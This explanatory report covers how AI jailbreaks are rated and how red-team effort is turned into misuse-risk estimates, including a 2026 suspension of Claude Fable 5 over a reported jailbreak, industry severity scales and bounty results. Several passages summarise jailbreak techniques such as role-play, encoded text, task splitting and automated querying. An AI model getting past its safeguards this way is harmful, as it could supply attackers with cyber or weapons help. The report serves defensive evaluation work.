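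GAO tested older models, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Better safeguards in the newer models probably explain some of the difference between GAO's and FAR.AI's results, but these labels are too broad to show how much. Going by version numbers, the Claude 4 and GPT-5 families also include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either.

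The topics overlap only in part, since FAR.AI's requests include explosives but none of its five domains covers a physical attack on the electrical grid. The kind of information also differed, because Timm and colleagues tried to exclude technical requests that someone could pass off as innocent, whereas a plan for an attack includes many facts with everyday uses, such as maps and the dates of public events. A chatbot can hardly refuse everyone who asks for such facts, so GAO's investigators could collect part of what they needed through permitted questions, much as the Iranian malware developer in Anthropic's threat report did by splitting up the work.

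Persistence probably made a large difference, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' tests. FAR.AI's program had 1,500 attacks, but after a refusal it could only move on to the next prepared text. A GAO investigator could read the refusal, guess what had caused it and rephrase. Most of the malicious users in the threat reports also reworded or divided their requests, so GAO imitated them more closely in this respect. But GAO didn't publish its prompts or describe its investigators' skills, so other testers can't repeat the attack or judge how unusual it was. FAR.AI's method is easier to repeat and allows fair comparisons between models.

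Even if everything else were equal, the two tests' results would differ because they defined success differently. An attack that opened up half of a domain's requests would not count as universal in FAR.AI's test, but half might be more than enough for a single plan. An attacker who wants to make an unfamiliar weapon may need dozens of reliable answers in a row, and one successful session on a simpler attack is weak evidence that they could get them. Some rating schemes score how severe each failure is, but neither organisation did. A developer that used only FAR.AI's threshold could pass a model that gives a patient user everything needed for one attack, and GAO's criterion alone would not have distinguished between the four chatbots.

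## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026, after learning of one reported jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published another in November. Both scales rate the effort an attack takes and the harm it could do.

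### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

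Two days after the release, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* summarizes reports from several American outlets, which relied on unnamed sources. One source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But someone familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes' notice and had heard of no national security threat before that. Both accounts could be true if nobody mentioned national security in the earlier talks.

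Anthropic received the order, an export control directive, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* says these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, about 19 days after the order.

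Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the new classifier may not have been what changed the government's mind. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quick reports of significant jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no specific reason in the statement quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, saying only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

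The new classifier flags more of legitimate users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the system sends those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Nieuws.nl, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that this information was supposed to be off limits and could be used in cyberattacks. In its first statement, Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known and did not mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on 30 June.

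Anthropic mainly argued that an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, all leading developers would have to stop releasing new models.

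These retests are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is, because a jailbreak that draws out easy vulnerabilities might also draw out hard ones, and Anthropic describes no attempt to use it on harder targets. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much help the weaker models had, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find when the model is told which piece of code contains it.

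Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had reached only its *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones slip through. This margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier without unlocking anything dangerous. The vulnerability finding fits this description, because the list of uses that Anthropic published in July counts finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low risk. The exploit code fits less well. The same list counts exploit development as high risk and something Fable 5 should refuse, so by Anthropic's own classification, at least one of Amazon's results seems to have gone beyond the safety margin.

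The government's reasons are harder to assess, since its letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Financial Express, officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, but it is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China. The block is only mildly reassuring, because resellers have given people in blocked countries access to Claude before.

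AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* gives a better reason to take a narrow jailbreak seriously, which is that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous if they are aimed at high-risk domains. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards. An official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could reasonably want to know how much the method could unlock before leaving the model online. On the public evidence, the order still looks disproportionate to what Amazon obtained, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

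### Two scales with the same four parts

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

*Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a cybersecurity expert's work or makes experts much faster, and that would have severe consequences if misused. SecurityBrief UK notes that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

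*Breadth* is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that the jailbreak works for. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once they know the technique. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Anthropic scores an attacker's expertise in hacking under capability gain and their expertise in handling language models under ease of weaponization.

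Raters may never lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if a jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, based on its own experience of preventing misuse and on feedback from partners and the government.

Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework, also limited to cybersecurity, has four very similar parts, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what the lowest and highest scores mean:

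| Part | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
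| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two parts measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Raters add the two results to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain is the most important part, and the Forum uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary platform policies and security ratings.

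Kumari reports in *Explained* that version 1.0 of the framework is an initial release, which the Forum will test on different jailbreaks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime.

Both schemes compare a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of rating. A rating therefore needs a date, because it can change even if what the model does stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

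Other schemes leave out effort altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of ten:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors that the jailbreak affects, M is the share of models, R is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average fidelity of the output. A jailbreak scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%. The score is useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but it could be the same for a prompt that anyone can paste and an attack that took a year to develop.

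### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose that someone posts a role-play prompt on a public forum. Anyone can paste it into a chat, and it makes the model write simple attack scripts that are slightly better than free ones. Suppose also that a team of specialists spends four months and a large computing budget on another jailbreak. Theirs makes the model find and exploit vulnerabilities almost as well as it would without safeguards, but an experienced user has to guide it. On the Forum's 0-to-3 scales, they might score as follows:

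| | Forum prompt | Specialists' jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple total | 9 | 6 |

Adding up the four scores gives the forum prompt a much higher total than the specialists' jailbreak, although the prompt gives an attacker very little added capability. The Forum's floor and ceiling, which are based on capability gain, should correct this. They presumably apply to the final rating, because applying them to each of the other three scores would force all four to be equal. The forum prompt's low gain would then keep it out of the highest ratings, and the specialists' high gain would keep their jailbreak out of the lowest.

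Under Anthropic's draft, scoring stops only when the gain is zero, so the forum prompt, with a gain of 1, would still be scored. If the axes carried equal weight, it would score higher than the specialists' jailbreak on that scale too. Raters could raise the jailbreak's score if they thought it too low, but they couldn't lower the forum prompt's score.

Adding the scores is reasonable if each point stands for a fixed multiple, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Suppose each point means four times as much. The specialists' two extra points for gain make each use of their jailbreak 4² = 16 times as harmful. The forum prompt's five extra points for deployment and discovery make its use 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely, so it creates 1,024 / 16 = 64 times as much risk overall. That could be correct for a prompt that thousands of people try. It would be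 badly wrong if a point for deployment or discovery stood for a smaller multiple than a point for gain, and Anthropic presents no attack data that would show how they compare.

The two jailbreaks also suit different attackers. The forum prompt matters mainly to novices, who will find it and can use it. An intelligence service would have no use for it, but has the resources to develop the specialists' jailbreak or one like it. A single rating hides this difference, but readers can work out from the four separate scores who could carry out each attack. Companies that publish a rating should therefore also publish the scores behind it.

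The separate scores also distinguish the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. The Cylance bypass would have scored low for ease of discovery and high for ease of deployment. If the specialists' jailbreak leaked, its ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 and its total from 6 to 9, the same as the forum prompt's. Other attackers could then skip the four months of work, but they would still need an experienced user to guide the model.

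### Judging how hard a jailbreak is to find

The first person to report a jailbreak can say how long it took to find, but someone else might have found it in an afternoon or not at all. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so the time depends on the subject as well as the attacker. FAR.AI's price per jailbreak is easier to compare between models, but it applies only to attacks built from its own techniques. AI Frontiers mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found none on that model.

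Anthropic's draft also confuses difficulty with secrecy. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. It gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. A simple trick that one researcher has reported confidentially therefore seems to qualify for both zero and the full score. Confidentiality reduces the immediate danger, but someone else could discover the trick the next day. Scoring how hard a jailbreak is to find separately from how many people already know about it would remove the ambiguity. Publication would then change only the second score.

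The parts of the score are not independent either. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that attacks built by the group's expert were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more domains. If extra effort tends to produce broader jailbreaks, the most dangerous ones will often score low for ease of discovery, which lowers their total. A rater should not treat that low score as a reason to delay a fix, because a well-funded attacker may already have found them.

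### Who does the rating

The people who know most about a jailbreak usually work for the company whose model it breaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale for rating jailbreaks would have the same credibility problem if those companies ran it as a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It recommends moving the work to an independent industry group, ideally OWASP, which is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

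The rule about zero gain clearly serves Anthropic's interest. If its retests are right, Amazon's jailbreak offered nothing beyond existing tools and would be rated CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, even though the finding led to two models being taken offline worldwide. The rule turns Anthropic's main argument from June into a standard for future cases. The scale would not have settled the dispute, because a government that believed the technique could reach harder vulnerabilities would have given it a high score for gain. But both sides could at least have used the scale to identify what they disagreed about, and then tested it.

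The rule is sensible, since some attackers respond to a refusal by switching models. But once one company's poorly protected model provides a capability, the rule lets other companies give a lower rating to jailbreaks that unlock the same capability, which gives those companies less reason to fix the jailbreaks. To discourage this, a developer could publish a second score for capability gain that leaves other companies' poorly protected models out of the comparison.

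Other raters also have an interest in the score. A competitor may want it to be high, and so may a researcher hoping for a reward. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak to the government, offers Claude through its own cloud service and later joined Anthropic in drafting the scale. CAISI would be a more independent rater, since it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards and could check for itself whether weaker models give the same answers.

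Even with an impartial rating, a developer would not know when the government will act. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic its own framework for judging models' cyber risks, but does not plan to publish the details. A company and officials could therefore agree that a jailbreak was CJS-2, and the company still would not know whether that was enough for another suspension.

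Software security has used a similar score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on the score. One problem with the score is that it doesn't account for where the flawed software runs. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak ratings to have the same problem, since breaking a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than breaking a model that controls a company's systems. Where the model runs matters less when the attacker only wants its answers.

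The other problem is that a severity score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, partly from records of real attacks. AI developers could collect similar data by searching their records for a reported jailbreak and counting the accounts that had already tried it. They would miss some disguised versions, but the count would be better evidence than a rater's guess of how easily attackers find the technique. Anthropic already requires Fable customers' data to be kept for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks.

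## From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Severity ratings rank jailbreaks against each other, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm its safeguards will probably let through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate this. A hypothetical developer pays red teamers to get past the safeguards, records how long they take, and uses a simple model to convert those hours into expected harm per year.

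### From hours to expected harm

The attacker in this safety case is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts draw up a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Red teamers try to get the answers in any order and with any wording, and a grader compares each answer with one from a model without safeguards. For each red teamer, the developer then plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent.

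The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, it bans nobody, but tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their recorded time. To find out how many hours to add, a second red team tries to get new accounts past identity checks. Experts then adjust that number for illegal methods the team can't try.

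The test should also apply fixes at a pace that a real attacker would face. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer could use one jailbreak to get answers to the whole set of requests before the first fix, whereas a novice doing laboratory work might need only a few answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore applies a fix after every three answered requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

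The model has seven inputs, and only the last comes from the red team:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How attackers differ in the hours they will spend | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t hours with no assistant | Expert judgement |
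| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per hour with an unguarded assistant | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| E(r) | Hours needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

The expected harm per year, R, is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who give up early to the most patient. The developer calculates R once with p_none and once with p_post, the chance of success when the safeguards are on. It derives p_post from the red team's results:

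p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Safeguards delay an attacker but don't change what the assistant can do. If 50 requests would take 100 hours with an unguarded assistant and evading the safeguards takes another 40, the attacker needs 140 hours to reach the same chance of success. The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below a threshold set in advance.

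The published formula for harm without an assistant mistakenly uses p_pre, when it should use p_none under the paper's definitions. A developer who copied the formula would compare an assistant with safeguards to one without them, and would get a negative uplift for almost any safeguard.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that a fixed number occur each year, spread evenly. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day. Clymer and colleagues describe these as assumptions "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative", meaning that they can be set to overestimate the risk rather than underestimate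 it.

### A small example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage, and that the developer will accept up to $50 million a year of added expected harm. Every 100 hours of useful work gives a person a 0.2% chance of success without an assistant and a 2% chance with an unguarded one. Eighty of the 100 people will spend 100 hours before giving up, 18 will spend 300 hours, and two will spend 1,000.

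Red teamers need 80 hours to get all the necessary requests past the safeguards. Bans add 70 hours, and fixes add another 100 because attackers have to find new jailbreaks, so the total is 250 hours. Anyone who can't spare that much time works without the assistant. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks per year:

| Hours each person will spend | People | No assistant | Unguarded assistant | Safeguards cost 80 hours | Safeguards cost 250 hours |
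|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 18 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Total | 100 | 0.31 | 3.08 | 1.48 | 0.64 |

With no bans or fixes, the assistant adds about 1.17 successful attacks a year, or $117 million of expected harm. With both, it adds about 0.33 attacks, or $33 million, which is below the limit. The decision to release the model therefore depends on the estimates for bans and fixes. If attackers could replace a banned account without effort, safeguards would take up only 180 hours, and the added harm would be $61 million. Replacement this easy is plausible for an attacker like the operator of the virology platform in Anthropic's threat report, who returned within days of a ban.

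Once the safeguards take 250 hours to bypass, the 80 least patient people gain nothing. Nearly four fifths of the remaining added harm comes from the two most patient people, so the developer would learn little about most of the risk from further testing against the other 98.

The example also uses a single evasion time for everyone, which can badly distort the estimate. Suppose half of the attackers in each group would need 10 hours and the other half 490. The average is still 250, but the added harm rises from $33 million to $137 million, because many attackers who would give up early can now evade the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the whole range of red-team results. Readers cannot repeat that calculation if a developer reports only an average time.

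### One finder and many users

Suppose that someone outside the group of 100 attackers spends 2,000 hours on the same model and finds a universal jailbreak. This person doesn't want to hurt anybody and posts the jailbreak online to show that it can be done. All 100 attackers can then copy it, even though a red team of people like them would probably have missed it, since none of them would work for more than 1,000 hours.

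Their evasion time falls almost to zero, and the added harm rises to a rate of $277 million a year, more than eight times the earlier estimate. The average for the year is about $54 million, just over the limit, if the developer takes a month to fix the weakness, and about $38 million if the fix takes a week. The original estimate of what a typical attacker could do was correct, but it didn't account for the possibility that evasion could suddenly become much easier.

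Many people who each have little chance of success can together make such a discovery likely. If 10,000 hobbyists try in a year and each has a one in 5,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. A red team of 200 equally skilled people would have only a 4% chance. The developer could run that test, find nothing, and still face a published jailbreak within the year.

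Publication also breaks the model's assumption that attempts are independent, because one person's discovery reduces the time everyone else needs. Clymer and colleagues account for this by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to carry out an attack even with an unguarded assistant. They conclude that a developer who promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month would act in time. The simple yearly average in the invented example leaves out this delay and so overstates the harm from a short-lived jailbreak.

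### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

The argument from delay depends on attackers needing the assistant throughout their work. Someone with a jailbreak that lasts one day could ask every question they can think of and save the answers. The model rules this out by assuming that extra requests bring no benefit. That is reasonable for troubleshooting, since a novice can't ask about a failed experiment before it fails, but less so for instructions that a person could save and follow later. The simulation also assumes that publication doesn't attract more attackers. If news of a jailbreak doubled the number of attempts, it would double the expected harm.

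A test against typical attackers is less misleading when a jailbreak is hard to pass on, for instance because only experienced users can operate it. Jailbreaks sold privately are an intermediate case. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when novices could afford them. One purchase may be enough, because every other copy stops working once the developer fixes the flaw. But this also gives sellers good reason to be careful about whom they sell to.

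### What red teams have measured

The bounty test of Anthropic's early filters shows roughly how much effort lies behind a finding of no universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). This estimate may be too high because it relies on usage logs and participants' own reports.

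That is about 26 hours per active participant, which is very different from one person working for 4,720 hours and learning from each failure. The test is therefore weak evidence about someone as patient as the finder in the invented example. By the statistical rule Timm and colleagues used for searches that find nothing, no success among 183 people is also compatible with about one in 60 similar people succeeding, and a popular chatbot has far more than 60 users who would enjoy trying.

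Participants submitted 113 reports and earned a total of $95,000. They tried role-play, encoded text, text inside images, and conversations that gradually became harmful. Some split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, and some used other AI models to help them. The best reports mostly reworded a question until it looked innocent or drew out very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader but weren't necessarily very useful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had attacked the grading more than the filters. Participants therefore spent some of the measured hours satisfying a grader, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

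The result also depends on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question that was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, but only four did for the hardest. The filters in this test were too strict for a commercial product, since they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and attackers might have broken a looser version sooner.

Sharma and colleagues also roughly estimated what their result meant for harm. They imagined an attacker working through a scientific process who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. If the process has ten steps and the answers are independent, the attacker gets all ten in detail only 0.6% of the time. The estimate supports their focus on universal jailbreaks, but it would understate the risk if the attacker could look up the missing details elsewhere.

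Government testers measure a different kind of attacker. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute's red team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions to an AI system until it gave dangerous instructions. Few novices could build such a tool. The institute's times for breaking safeguards are better read as estimates of how long a skilled attacker needs to find a method that everyone else can then copy.

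These times vary widely. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the rise from ten minutes to over seven hours for biological misuse was a 40-fold increase in expert effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as an improvement between model generations, but the figure compares only two systems. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, has said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' took about five hours.

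In the institute's more recent test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the red team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. We can't tell from this whether safeguards have stopped improving since the seven-hour result, because the two tests covered different kinds of misuse.

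OpenAI also invited outsiders to attack GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five test questions, each in a new chat, without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity. The prize was therefore aimed at skilled attackers who could find a reusable prompt. It did not cover someone who gets the five answers through five different conversations without a reusable prompt, although that person would have the same information.

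### Whom developers plan for

A developer can't choose the right red team without first deciding whom the safeguards are for. Zhang collected the relevant descriptions from safety policies in force on 21 April 2026. Six large companies describe their attackers as follows:

| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking |
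| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, teams with expert support | No description |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Meta | Anyone from small, unskilled cells to well-resourced expert groups | Expert teams, as a standard of comparison |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific education, up to PhD-level experts | Anyone from low-skilled attackers to well-resourced experts |
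| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background, and experts | Professional hackers and people acting alone |

Zhang quotes these phrases without the sentences around them, and some may describe who would gain from a model rather than who would try to jailbreak it. For example, a policy may be meant to stop a novice who wants a weapon, but the novice may use a jailbreak made by a specialist who has no interest in weapons.

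Clymer and colleagues are more explicit about which attackers their safety case covers. They claim that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route to harm, and they leave out experts and funded groups. They also exclude fast attacks, because a developer could not respond in time to someone who needs only a few answers. Their evidence for leaving out attackers other than novices is expert judgement of the model's capabilities, so the claim weakens as models improve. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

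The stricter refusals that OpenAI applies to riskier accounts should help against someone whose earlier requests looked suspicious, but they won't do much against someone who finds a jailbreak on one account and then uses it for harm on another with a clean record.

### Zhang's threat-actor taxonomy

Zhang's own proposal, dated June 2026, is a standard form for describing attackers before a test begins. It rates them on six attributes:

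| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Achieves what experts had thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
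| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four levels and the other attributes have five, so the form can describe 12,500 different attackers. Its main benefit is separating qualities that words such as "sophisticated" combine. For example, a radicalised microbiologist with a university laboratory but little money calls for different tests from a small criminal gang with money and technical skill but little knowledge of its targets. For the microbiologist, Zhang suggests planning tasks and participants with scientific expertise.

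The levels are hard to apply. Zhang places the microbiologist at the second level of technical sophistication, which means running one's own copy of a model, but describes someone who has used little besides consumer chatbots. Zhang puts the criminal gang at the third level for "intermediate" fluency, although the taxonomy uses that word for the second. Since Zhang's own examples don't fit the definitions, two companies will probably disagree about which levels to assign to attackers.

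The taxonomy also doesn't cover what an attacker can borrow from others. Zhang suggests that tests against the least sophisticated attackers might use prompt-based jailbreaks, while tests against experts might include retraining the model. This is sensible if the novice tests include prompts that experts wrote and novices can copy. Testing only prompts that a novice would invent repeats the mistake in the one-finder example. The form also doesn't record motive, which determines whether someone with the money and time for an attack will spend them on it.

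### Paid testers and unpaid attackers

Clymer and colleagues want red teamers who are more skilled than novices, so that the test understates how well the safeguards will work in practice. They would pay contractors a wage plus a bonus for each contribution to the estimated risk, drop those who do much worse than the others, and exclude anyone with shares in the company. These rules make red teamers less likely to go easy on the safeguards, but the team will still differ from real attackers. A good jailbreaker may know little biology, as Li and colleagues found when their red teamers struggled to recover hazardous knowledge. Red teamers also have to obey the law, so they can't buy a stolen account as a misuser might.

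Red teamers and real attackers also differ in the feedback they get. A novice attacker may lose weeks by following a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues consider imitating this by withholding the correct answers and penalising red teamers heavily for wrong submissions. Their main version lets red teamers submit repeatedly and see their scores, which makes the task easier. The bounty participants in Sharma and colleagues' test also learned which answers had passed, though they usually got this feedback only once before a final try. Such feedback partly makes up for a red team's limited time, but nobody has measured by how much.

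Paying red-teamers can also lead them to stop searching too early. Sharma and colleagues paid participants for answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, but a person who needed the rest to build a weapon would keep going. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

### Guessing how hard people will try

The estimate of how many hours attackers will spend is much less certain than the red team's hours. In the invented example, two of the 100 people would spend 1,000 hours, but experts could hardly tell whether the right number is two or six. If it is six, and the extra four come from the least patient group, the added harm rises from $33 million to $85 million, well over the limit, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

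Past attacks offer a starting point for estimating how long attackers spend preparing. Zhang cites a study of terrorism in the United States that had usable planning times for 272 of 1,360 cases. About a quarter of these attackers planned for 20 days or less, and about a quarter for more than 285 days, which supports including some very patient people in the model. But the data cover only a fifth of the cases, measure calendar days rather than working hours, and come from a period when few attackers could have used an AI assistant.

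An assistant may also change how long people persist. In the model, people are willing to spend the same amount of time whether or not they have an assistant. But a novice who would have given up after a week in the library may carry on for months if an assistant gives them a useful answer every evening. That would add risk that the formula leaves out.

### Rare attackers with more skill and money

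The safety case assumes a novice with less than $30,000, a budget limit that fits most past terrorists. Zhang cites an analysis of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000 in today's money. But a model calibrated on typical plots would leave out the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin.

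Such groups can account for most of the expected harm even if they are rare. To continue the invented example, suppose that one well-funded group appears every two years, that a successful attack by it would cause $1 billion of damage, and that the guarded assistant raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%. The added expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $50 million a year, compared with $33 million from all 100 novices. An estimate that left out the group would omit more than half of the total.

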